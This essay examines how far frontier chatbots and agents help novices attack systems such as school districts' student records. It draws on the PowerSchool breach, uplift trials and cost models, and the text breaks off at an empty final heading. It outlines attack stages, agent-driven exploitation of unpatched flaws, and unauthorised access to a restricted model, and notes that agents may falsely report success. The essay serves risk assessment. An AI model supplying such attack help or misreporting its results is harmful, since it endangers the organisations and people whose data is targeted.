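# Hacking by non-experts with frontier AI: how much the models help and how access is limited

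## The worry, and the terms needed to discuss it

A non-expert here is someone without training or experience in breaking into computers, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The usual example is a teenager who cannot hack and asks such a model to get into a school district's records, perhaps to change a grade. A poorly defended district is safer because few pupils know how to attack a computer network. The worry is that a model could supply that skill to anyone who asks.

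A Los Angeles Times column from April 2026 gave the example in almost those words. On April 7, the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as so good at finding software flaws that it would release the model only to about 40 companies, so they could repair their products first. In *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, Chabria wrote that a teenage son could now get into the district's system "with pretty much minimal knowledge". She also imagined him accidentally bringing down California's power grid. She relied on Anthropic's own statements and an interview with one AI safety researcher, and cited no trial in which a teenager had attempted anything of the kind.

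School staff were already uneasy. In *Things That Scare Me and Keep Me Up at Night*, Bushweller (2026) interviewed William Brackett, who runs technology for an elementary school district near Chicago. To show how fast things were moving, Brackett described a small firm that tests districts' defences by imitating real attacks. The firm's head used to employ a team of seven for this work.

Security professionals have tended to be calmer, though not complacent. The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a Reuters piece, quoted a researcher with early access to Mythos who had been finding more bugs with AI than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and who found checking them the hard part. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* treated the announcement partly as marketing, since the company Aisle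 had reproduced the published results with smaller and cheaper models. It still accepted that models from several developers are becoming very good at finding and exploiting flaws. These assessments concern skilled users and leave open how much the models would help the teenager.

### What there is to break into

A school district typically keeps grades, attendance and discipline records in a student information system, a database that people log in to through a web page with a user name and password. An outside company often runs it. One such company is PowerSchool, and 80% of school districts in North America use its products, according to Levine (2026), in *'Addicted to hacking'*. Teachers, office staff and pupils all have accounts, with different permissions. A teacher can change grades, while a pupil can normally only view their own.

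The company's support staff also have accounts, some of which open the records of many districts at once, so an attacker can reach a district's data without accessing any machine the district owns. The privacy commissioners of two Canadian provinces examined a breach at PowerSchool and found that school bodies had failed to limit support staff's remote access to the time needed for a particular repair (OIPC Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*). Public bodies remain responsible for protecting records that a company holds for them. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the education department is the public body responsible for the data in PowerSchool's system (OIPC Newfoundland and Labrador, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026).

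School networks hold other systems besides student records. Education Week (2018) described two boys in a suburban district near Detroit who obtained the logins, locker combinations, lunch balances and grades of all 15,000 of their schoolmates. They could also read teachers' email and test answers, and control the security cameras. The district expelled them. A year later, Education Week (2019) reported on a 15-year-old in Riverside, California, who tricked teachers into giving him their login details and then changed his own and other pupils' grades, which took little technical knowledge. So pupils were doing what the scenario describes before any AI model could help them, and most intruders still reach school data through stolen or weak logins. Any claim about what AI adds has to be compared with what people can already do using these methods.

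### Flaws, logins and chains of steps

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a broader definition that also includes weak security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to break in, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* gives students much the same definitions. A patch protects only those who install it. A district that is months behind on its updates has publicly known flaws, and these may be all an attacker needs.

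A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Much of the alarm about Mythos concerned zero-days, because finding one used to take a skilled person a lot of work. They matter less to the school scenario than the headlines suggest, because someone who wants to get into a poorly maintained network can usually look for an old flaw or for credentials, meaning login details such as a user name and password. An attacker with working credentials needs no exploit to get in, because the system treats him as the account's owner.

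An attack chain is the series of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. To steal or alter records, for example, an attacker must find a way into the network, reach the part that holds the records, copy or change them, and avoid being noticed. If a chain has five steps and someone has an 80% chance of completing each, independently of the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that helps with four steps and fails at the fifth may leave a beginner stuck.

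### Chatbots, agents and safeguards

How much a model can help depends on what it can do besides answer questions. A chatbot gives answers that the user must act on, while an agent runs programs itself, looks at the results and tries again. The same model can serve as either, because the difference lies largely in the harness, the ordinary code that connects a model to tools such as web search and lets it run programs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that the harness matters as much as the model, and notes that improving a harness doesn't require massive data or data centres.

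The distinction between a chatbot and an agent is probably the most important one for a non-expert. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice well enough to follow it and to notice when it has gone wrong. An agent's user needs less of this understanding, and the newest agents can carry out much of an attack themselves.

Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for its users. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so users can avoid them with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter.

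### Measuring the help

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than a similar person does with only ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers can express it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners succeed at a practice break-in using only web search, and 25 of another 100 succeed with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points as a difference (25% minus 10%), or 2.5 as a ratio (25 divided by 10).

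The ratio can be large even when the difference is small. If the model raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the ratio is 5, which sounds alarming, but the difference is 0.4 percentage points. Whether that is a small effect depends on how many people try. Among 10,000 attempts, it means 40 more break-ins. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which can easily happen when the task is hard and the participants are beginners.

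Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, chief information security officer at the firm Contrast Security, says he expects the largest gains among people with some development or technical background who used to get stuck or take too long. This is one practitioner's opinion. The term "non-expert" covers both a computer science student who has never hacked anything and a 14-year-old who has never written code, and a result for the student may not carry over to the 14-year-old.

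### Two kinds of insider

Discussions of this subject use "insider" for two different kinds of people. The first kind has legitimate access to the target. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, counts anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, including contractors and vendors as well as employees. In a school district, that covers teachers and support technicians, and also pupils, who have accounts and see every day how staff use theirs. Insiders of this kind start several steps along the attack chain, with or without AI.

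The other has legitimate access to a restricted model. When a developer offers a model only to approved users, any of them could pass it on. This happened with Mythos on the day it was announced, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group combined that access with information from an earlier leak. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Lindner was not surprised, and thought that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access.

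A pupil with a school account is an insider who can already log in to the target, the school's computer systems, but has no access to the restricted model. Limits on who may use the model do not affect the pupil's access to those systems.

### The PowerSchool case

In May 2025, federal prosecutors charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student at Assumption University in Worcester, Massachusetts, for his part in what journalists describe as the biggest cyberattack in US education history.

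The charging document, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Information* (2025), begins with a different victim, a telecommunications company whose customer data an unknown person had stolen in 2022. In April 2024 Lane, then in his last year of high school, wrote to the company anonymously and demanded $200,000 in bitcoin not to publish the data. He later lowered the demand to $75,000. In May he told an accomplice that they needed to hack another company, one that would pay.

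On or about September 4, 2024, Lane used a PowerSchool contractor's credentials to enter the company's network, and he took one customer's data the same day. He seems not to have stolen the credentials himself. Prosecutors attributed the theft to others who deal in such access, and Levine reports that the credentials were available online. PowerSchool did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and the company has acknowledged that this enabled the hack, according to The Record's *Prosecutors seek 7-year prison term for ‘sophisticated’ PowerSchool hacker*. On December 19 Lane leased a server in Ukraine, and the next day records from PowerSchool's customers, including Social Security numbers and medical information, began to arrive there. On December 28 the company received a demand for 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million.

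The usual figures for the breach, about 60 million students and 10 million teachers, come from that ransom demand. Prosecutors and reporters have since repeated them, but the people who made the demand had an incentive to exaggerate. A PowerSchool spokesperson told Levine that not all customers were affected and declined to say how many individuals were. CHCH's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach* reports that the Ontario privacy commissioner's count for Canada is about 5.2 million. Some of the records were decades old, according to K-12 Dive, so many of the people counted as students had left school long before the breach.

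PowerSchool paid the ransom. A few months later, school districts in North Carolina and Canada received new threats based on the same data, because someone connected with the breach had kept a copy. Lane says he did not know. Prosecutors put PowerSchool's losses at just over $14 million, including the ransom and identity protection for the people affected. On October 14, 2025, a federal judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered him to repay about $14 million. He had pleaded guilty on June 6, 2025, according to Dissent (2025), *PowerSchool hacker pleads guilty, released on personal recognizance bond*, which was published that day. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the sentence, *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025), mistakenly dates the plea to June 2024, before he had broken into PowerSchool.

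Prosecutors don't mention AI in the charging document or in their twelve-page argument on the sentence, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2025). The account of his hacking that Lane gave to Levine doesn't include any AI tool either. Chatbots were easy to get in 2024, so he may have used one for something, but there is no evidence that he did.

Lane was young but experienced. According to the memorandum, his attacks went back to at least 2021 and had at least six other victims, including foreign government bodies. The recommended sentence included an increase for his "intricate knowledge of computer science, programming, and coding". Lane's side agreed to the calculation that contained this increase, so the description of his skill doesn't rest only on prosecutors, who want a defendant to look formidable. He also told Levine that he had been a prolific criminal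 by 15 and had helped to build a tool for finding flaws in websites. The first step of the PowerSchool break-in took little of this skill, because a working login and a missing security check were enough. His experience presumably mattered more afterwards, when he went unnoticed for months, moved the data abroad and hid the money. A beginner with the same login would still have had to do all of that.

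## What a beginner lacks and what a model can supply

Many attacks, like the PowerSchool breach, have some easy steps and some hard ones. How much a model helps a beginner depends on which steps he cannot do himself and whether the model can do all of them.

Security specialists divide attacks into stages to work out what an attacker lacks and what a model can supply. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a seven-stage list from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which runs from reconnaissance (studying the target) to whatever the attacker does once inside. AI systems can now help at several such stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such lists usually end once the data has been stolen or the machines are down. The account below also covers collecting the money, for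 beginners who want it, and escaping the police, which every beginner has to do.

### The stages of an attack

Choosing a target means finding an organisation worth attacking and learning who works there, what software it runs and which of that software is out of date. A beginner could skip most of this by running someone else's scanning program or by attacking a place they already knew, as pupils do with their schools. A chatbot can explain the results of a scan, and an agent can run the scan, read public staff pages and sort the findings, but the user has to supply the motive for attacking a particular school.

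Getting in took either a talent for deception or enough programming skill to make an exploit work on a given machine, though beginners had ways around both. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, describes a market in which newcomers use ready-made scripts or buy an attack as a service. Access brokers steal logins and sell them, which is roughly how prosecutors said Lane got the credentials he used. A chatbot can also write a plausible email to a teacher or explain a published flaw. An agent can write an exploit for that flaw, run it and change it when it fails. Neither can use a flaw that the district has already patched, and a stolen password alone doesn't get past multifactor authentication.

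If the first account an attacker gets into doesn't hold the records he wants, he has to make sense of an unfamiliar network, gain wider permissions and find the machine that does. Ready-made kits help less here because networks differ, though a beginner could buy a login that already had wide permissions. With a chatbot, he has to describe what's on the screen, which he may not understand, while an agent can read the screen itself. With either tool, he doesn't know in advance which alarms the district has set or whether anyone is watching them.

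Taking or damaging data sometimes needs no skill. Someone logged in as a teacher can change a grade the way the teacher would. Copying a whole database takes storage and patience, and locking files for ransom takes malicious software, which beginners could rent. Rodriguez and colleagues list, among attempts at misuse, a request for help picking out sensitive documents from a large store, a tedious job that suits an agent well. But the model does not control whether the teacher who gave the original grade notices the change, or whether the district has backups good enough to recover from damage.

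Making money from hacking is hard. Hughes and colleagues describe administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as "boring" work, and consider the difficulty of automating it a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. A beginner could pay others to do it. A chatbot can draft the demand and explain how cryptocurrency works, and an agent can handle some of the correspondence. Neither can provide a victim who will pay, and Lane had none until he turned to PowerSchool.

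Models may help somewhat with avoiding arrest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the long-outdated model that Google DeepMind tested, solved 40% of the exercises in evading detection and hiding an attack's source, its best result in any category. But the user may still give himself away. He has to pay for the agent, the developer may keep a record of what he typed, and he may boast to his friends. He can also make an early mistake that doesn't stop the attack but identifies him and could lead to his arrest.

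### Which stages cost the most

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from frontier AI is that it could sharply reduce the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of money, time or skill. To find those stages, they asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate how many days and how much money a moderately skilled Google specialist would need to repeat each stage of thirteen historic attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Weaponization (preparing the malicious software or exploit) averaged about 36% of the cost, and reconnaissance about 19%.

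Weaponization makes up about 36% of an attack's cost on average, so a model that made it free would still leave about 64% of the cost. In major data breaches, the cases most like a theft of school records, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages, so help with any one stage saves less.

Cost shares are a poor guide to a beginner's position, however, because they describe how experts would spend their time on some of the most damaging attacks since 2010. Help with a stage saves an expert some days, but for a beginner who couldn't otherwise do that stage at all, it may make the attack possible, provided he can manage the other stages.

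### Why a chatbot helps less than its test scores suggest

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack, and tested three leading 2024 models on them. The models refused at most 10% of the questions. Two models answered correctly slightly more than half the time, and the other a third of the time.

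Newer models would score higher, but a beginner would still first need to know what to ask. The researchers named the operating system, tools and programming language in their questions, and limited each question to one small task. They left out requests such as how to hack a government agency's database, because the answer has many steps and depends on the target. A beginner would probably start with that kind of request. The scores therefore measure how much the models help someone who already knows which step comes next.

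A beginner also has to judge the model's answers. A wrong answer can look just like a right one, and an experienced user who spots it will ask again. If a beginner needs five correct answers in a row, each has an even chance of being correct, and he cannot recognise a wrong one, he will succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

The beginner then has to fix what fails. Commands that are correct in general often fail on a particular machine, and the reason may be in one line of a long error message. The model has only what the beginner copies into the chat, so if he leaves out that line, even a very good model can't reliably identify the cause.

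Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that chatbots speed up people who already have some technical knowledge but do not enable complete novices to carry out an attack. They added that a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training could change their conclusion about novices. In a later trial by the research organisation RAND, most participants struggled when using the chatbots available in August 2025.

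### What an agent takes over

An agent's harness passes the result of each command straight back to the model, so the user doesn't have to understand an error message well enough to describe it. The user states a goal, and the agent works out the questions that a beginner wouldn't have known to ask.

The harness can make a large difference. In an early experiment, described in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to a set of hacking exercises for beginners. Of the 25 levels that worked with their set-up, the model solved 18 alone and two more after a hint. It failed one level that involved unpacking a file with many layers of compression. Its commands closely resembled the right solution, but each ran in a fresh session, so the working folder didn't carry over from one command to the next. The researchers didn't attempt several other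 levels because their harness couldn't keep a session open. The model itself caused other failures. On one level, it kept returning to the first wrong option instead of trying the others.

By 2026 these obstacles had largely gone. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, solved each of the challenges from RAND's human trial in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a program hung. They point out that beginners used to need a more skilled programmer's code even to exploit a known flaw, and that an agent now writes and runs such code on demand.

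The people in the trial had chatbots built on 2025 models, while the agent ran on newer and stronger ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the models. The user also had to install the agent, which some people would find daunting, though a chatbot can talk them through it. The practice systems had no defenders to notice an intruder and shut them out. An agent that tries one thing after another may be easy to notice on a network that someone watches, but many school networks probably have nobody watching at night.

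### The arithmetic of a chain

A fairly small gain in reliability at each step can turn an attacker who almost never completes an attack into one who usually does. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has a 70% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, he completes all ten about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). With a 95% chance at each step, he completes them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

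In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that AI agents fail in much this way, with a constant risk of failure throughout a task, so that success falls exponentially with the task's length. On this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In the data he used, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by the research organisation METR, they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord now thinks the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk.

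The same point applies to break-ins, because assuming that the steps are independent ignores differences between targets. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step in the half of districts that are badly defended, and a 45% chance in the half that are well defended. The average is still 70%, but he completes all ten steps about 30% of the time, because he gets through nearly 60% of the weak districts and almost none of the strong ones. Multiplying the 70% average over ten steps gives only 3%. An attacker who doesn't mind which district he enters can also give up on the strong ones and try others.

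Retrying each failed step once would raise an agent's chance of completing a step from 70% to 91%, if the second try is independent of the first, and its chance of completing ten steps from 3% to 39%. Real retries probably help less, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs, in which an agent tackles the same task several times. In 83% of cases the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These were mostly software tasks rather than break-ins, but a step that the model cannot do will presumably block it every time.

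*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research group SaferAI, deals with part of the problem by using expert estimates of the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. It still counts every step as a pass or a fail, so an intruder who gets in but sets off an alarm has passed, even though his later chances are now worse.

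### How many people try

The chance of success is only one part of the total harm. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities:

expected harm = people who try × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | People who try | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2 | 1% | $50,000 | $1 million |
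| Better odds | 1,000 | 2 | 3% | $50,000 | $3 million |
| More people | 3,000 | 2 | 1% | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Both | 3,000 | 2 | 3% | $50,000 | $9 million |

Tripling the number of people who try increases the harm as much as tripling their odds of success, and the two effects multiply. The newcomers may be less likely to succeed than those who were already trying. If the 2,000 extra people in the third row succeeded only 0.25% of the time, they would add $500,000 of harm instead of $2 million.

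Murray and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine kinds of attack, with and without the AI of late 2025. They estimated that AI increased expected harm in seven. In the kind most like the PowerSchool case, attackers of fairly low skill buy credentials, steal data and demand money. For that kind, they estimated that AI did not improve the chance of success but caused one of the largest increases in the number of attacks. One would expect this if a purchased login had already made entry easy and AI mainly drew in more people or let them work faster.

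I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, the researchers used a language model playing five imaginary experts. Where they could compare the two, the humans expected much larger increases in harm. The method is also poorly suited to the teenager, because it scales up attacks that already happen and has little to scale if almost nobody of a given kind attacks a given kind of target today.

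*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates harm in dollars but assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, so its total is too high if they do benefit. It also ties the number of extra attacks to the existing number. This could make the total too low once agents work unattended, because the number of attacks would then depend less on the number of people involved. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves open how to compare a little help for very many novices with a lot of help for one dangerous attacker.

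*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks with poor odds can be worthwhile if there are enough of them, for attackers who want the most profit from many victims and don't care which ones. The argument is about skilled criminals who are short of labour. It extends to beginners only if an agent can replace the skill as well as the labour, and if beginners lose little when an attempt fails.

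### Whether skill is what holds people back

Many teenagers could already have tricked a teacher into revealing a password, as the boy in Riverside did, but most never tried. Perhaps lack of motive, fear of arrest and the difficulty of making money limit crime more than lack of skill does. If so, a model that supplies skill removes an obstacle that was stopping few people.

The forum research supports this objection. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. Newcomers also valued the company and identity they found on the forums as much as the knowledge. AI mainly disrupted areas that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud.

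Chatbots made it easy to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up logins or money, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Another count of phishing fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing messages had probably not been limiting phishing, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt chatbots. By contrast, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts estimated a larger increase in harm for amateur phishing than for any of the other eight scenarios. I trust the counts more than these estimates for the period the counts cover, but that period ended before current agents existed.

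A similar reply applies to the forum research, which describes early adoption, mostly of tools that still needed a competent user, whereas RAND's results with agents date from spring 2026. A teenager who gets everything he needs from an agent also has less reason to join a forum, so he might never appear in the data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) goes further and argues that one can no longer infer an attacker's skill from the complexity of the attack. Its evidence is largely cases reported by AI companies and Google's threat researchers, which can show that something is possible, but the forums are a better guide to what is common.

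The objection is strongest for crime committed for money. A pupil who wants a better grade, revenge or something to show his friends already has a target and doesn't need to make money from the hack. Whenever the password trick failed, lack of skill may well have been his main obstacle.

A beginner still has reason to fear arrest, and an agent can increase the danger by letting him make many attempts with little effort. If each attempt independently carried a 1% chance of identifying him, the chance of his being identified at least once in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 15-year-old might not make that calculation before he starts.

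## Experiments with human beginners

The most direct way to find out how much a model helps beginners is to give it to some of them, withhold it from others, and set everyone the same hacking tasks. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and few exist. The main one used chatbots from 2025, and an agent running on newer models later did far better on the same tasks.

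### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants included novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Only half of the participants could use AI. Their models, which they used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

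The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three complete attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of questions. Participants had eight hours for the harder chains.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced them even if the models had no effect.

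AI helped novices most with the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think the model gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every later step. We would expect this from a chatbot, because the first steps of an attack are similar on most systems, while the later ones depend on the particular machine. Such help may not lead to many successful break-ins, but it could lead more people to try, and to keep trying for longer. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

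Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because participants were randomly assigned a model, but the times cover only those who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, they were probably slow, and the ratio of 2.2 would understate how much time the model saved a typical novice.

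The models refused at least one query from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of that half, about a fifth of everyone with AI or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made participants less efficient, so a model without safeguards might have helped more. But refusals can't be the main reason people failed the harder chains, because nearly everyone in the half of AI users who had no refusals failed them too.

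### What a trial of this size can detect

An 18-point difference sounds too large to be an accident, but in a small trial it could be one. RAND's summary gives no group sizes. If the 157 people fell into two equal skill tiers, each half with AI and half without, there would be about 40 in each group. Suppose that 59% of 40 novices with AI finished the chain, and 41% of 40 novices without it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then

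1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 40 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 40) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The plausible values for the true uplift run from about −4 to +40 points. Since that range includes zero, the result is insignificant. It also includes 40 points, which would be a very large effect, so "insignificant" is a long way from "no uplift".

The next table shows how the margin shrinks as the groups grow, using the same invented completion rates.

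| People in each group | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a real 18-point uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points | 21% |
| 40 | 22 points | 37% |
| 120 | 12 points | 81% |
| 400 | 7 points | over 99% |

With 40 people in each group, a trial would miss a real 18-point uplift more often than not. The margin of error also depends on how many people succeed. If only 5% of novices finished without AI and 23% with it, the margin would be about 15 points, and the 18-point difference would barely reach statistical significance.

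The evidence for a difference between the two tiers is weaker still. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but both gains are uncertain, and with groups of 40 the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence. They mention that other studies have found that AI helps less skilled people more, which makes the pattern a little more credible than it would be from this trial alone.

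The failures on the harder chains are more informative. If none of 40 novices with AI had completed a chain, the true completion rate would be below about 7%, with 95% confidence. A few people may have succeeded, so the real bound is probably somewhat higher, but still low enough to rule out that a 2025 chatbot could take most beginners through a difficult attack. AI may not have enabled novices to do other hard practical work either. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed the laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

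### An earlier study at Meta

An older chatbot had made little difference either. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested the company's open-weight model Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems. The other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so these "novices" knew far more about computers than most teenagers do.

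All participants first spent an hour on a practice break-in with search engines but no model, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Llama to help. Wan and colleagues counted how many phases of the attack people completed, from studying the network to gaining wider permissions on the machine. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was significant, and no novice completed every phase in either hour.

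The main weakness of the study is that everyone did the two sessions in the same order. Novices may have done better in the second hour because they had practised in the first, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Two other problems could have had the opposite effect: the second session may have overlapped with some people's meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have complete records. Nobody can say which bias was larger. RAND avoided the practice problem by comparing different people, but this meant more variation between the groups.

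Meta was about to give the model away, so it had an interest in finding it harmless. The low result is still believable, because Llama also did badly when it worked alone. Wan and colleagues ran it 85 times as an agent against a practice server, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Novices also reported that using the model took less mental effort and that they felt they learned faster. This was an early sign of the help with getting started that RAND later measured.

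### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, RAND's researchers gave its challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour. Participants in the trial, even technical people with a chatbot to help them, had almost never completed the harder ones in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues point out that these models, unlike Mythos, were publicly available. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

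The timing of RAND's trial was unlucky. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that players of hacking contests noticed a sudden improvement in AI around January and February 2026, just as the trial was finishing. They attribute the improvement mainly to longer context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a longer one could hold a whole challenge and a long record of the agent's own attempts.

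The cause of the improvement is uncertain, because Macaulay and colleagues rely partly on players' impressions and on only three interviews, and because better models and harnesses arrived at about the same time. The improvement itself is easier to believe. Macaulay and colleagues run a university's competition programme, and they asked the organisers of a contest for beginners beforehand about their policy on AI. The organisers replied that language models were not much help. Macaulay and colleagues afterwards ran an agent they had built on the same contest, and it solved twenty challenges in under ten minutes.

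No beginner took part in RAND's follow-up. The prompts contained no expertise, but the people typing them knew the challenges, knew that each had a solution, and could recognise when a program had hung. A beginner might wait hours for a stuck program, or believe an agent that wrongly reports success. These problems would probably stop some beginners, but I doubt they would stop most determined ones, since another chatbot could help with many of them.

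A small trial could settle the matter. If beginners with an agent did as well as RAND's researchers, the uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points, and detecting an effect that large wouldn't take 157 participants. Even with eight people, the result would be statistically significant if all four with an agent succeeded and all four without one failed, because chance would produce a split that extreme only about 3% of the time. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with a 2026 agent.

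Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model benefit from what another model had already done to a target, which saved time and money. The figures for that attempt therefore make the attack look a little easier than it would be on an untouched system. But something similar could happen outside the laboratory, where a school district that has only partly cleaned up after one intruder may be easier for the next to attack.

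Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests like these, on systems without active defenders, will soon be too easy for researchers to learn much from them about the strongest models. They want tests in which people defend the systems, though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The lack of defenders is a serious gap in the evidence about attacks on banks but matters less for many school districts.

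### A beginner with an early agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner who used an open-source agent called Cybersecurity AI for almost a year. The beginner, who was also one of the two researchers, was a computer science student with about six years' experience of running and engineering computer systems, but she had never tried a hacking challenge. She mostly used the agent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were already old when the study came out.

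She attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the researchers compared her with 29 survey respondents who had tried challenges from it, though not all of them had tried all five. She solved four. One took her an hour, against an average of 2.3 hours for the others, and a hard one took her four hours, against 7.7. But she needed seven hours for a challenge meant for beginners, which took the others 1.8 hours on average, partly because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts.

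These comparisons are very rough. The survey respondents reported their own times, and only four of them had tried the hard challenge. Many of them used AI in their own work, so they aren't a comparison group without AI. The agent's developers gave the researchers early access and support. A student writing her thesis about the tool also had more reason to persist than most people.

Her own account is perhaps more useful than the times. She wrote that before the study she had not known "how and where to start", and that the agent gave her an overview and broke the problem into steps. This is close to what RAND called onboarding. On two of the four challenges she solved, she made more attempts than any of the survey respondents, and on all four she spent less time per attempt than they did on average. The agent seems to have let her try things that didn't work without losing much time.

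### What competitions add

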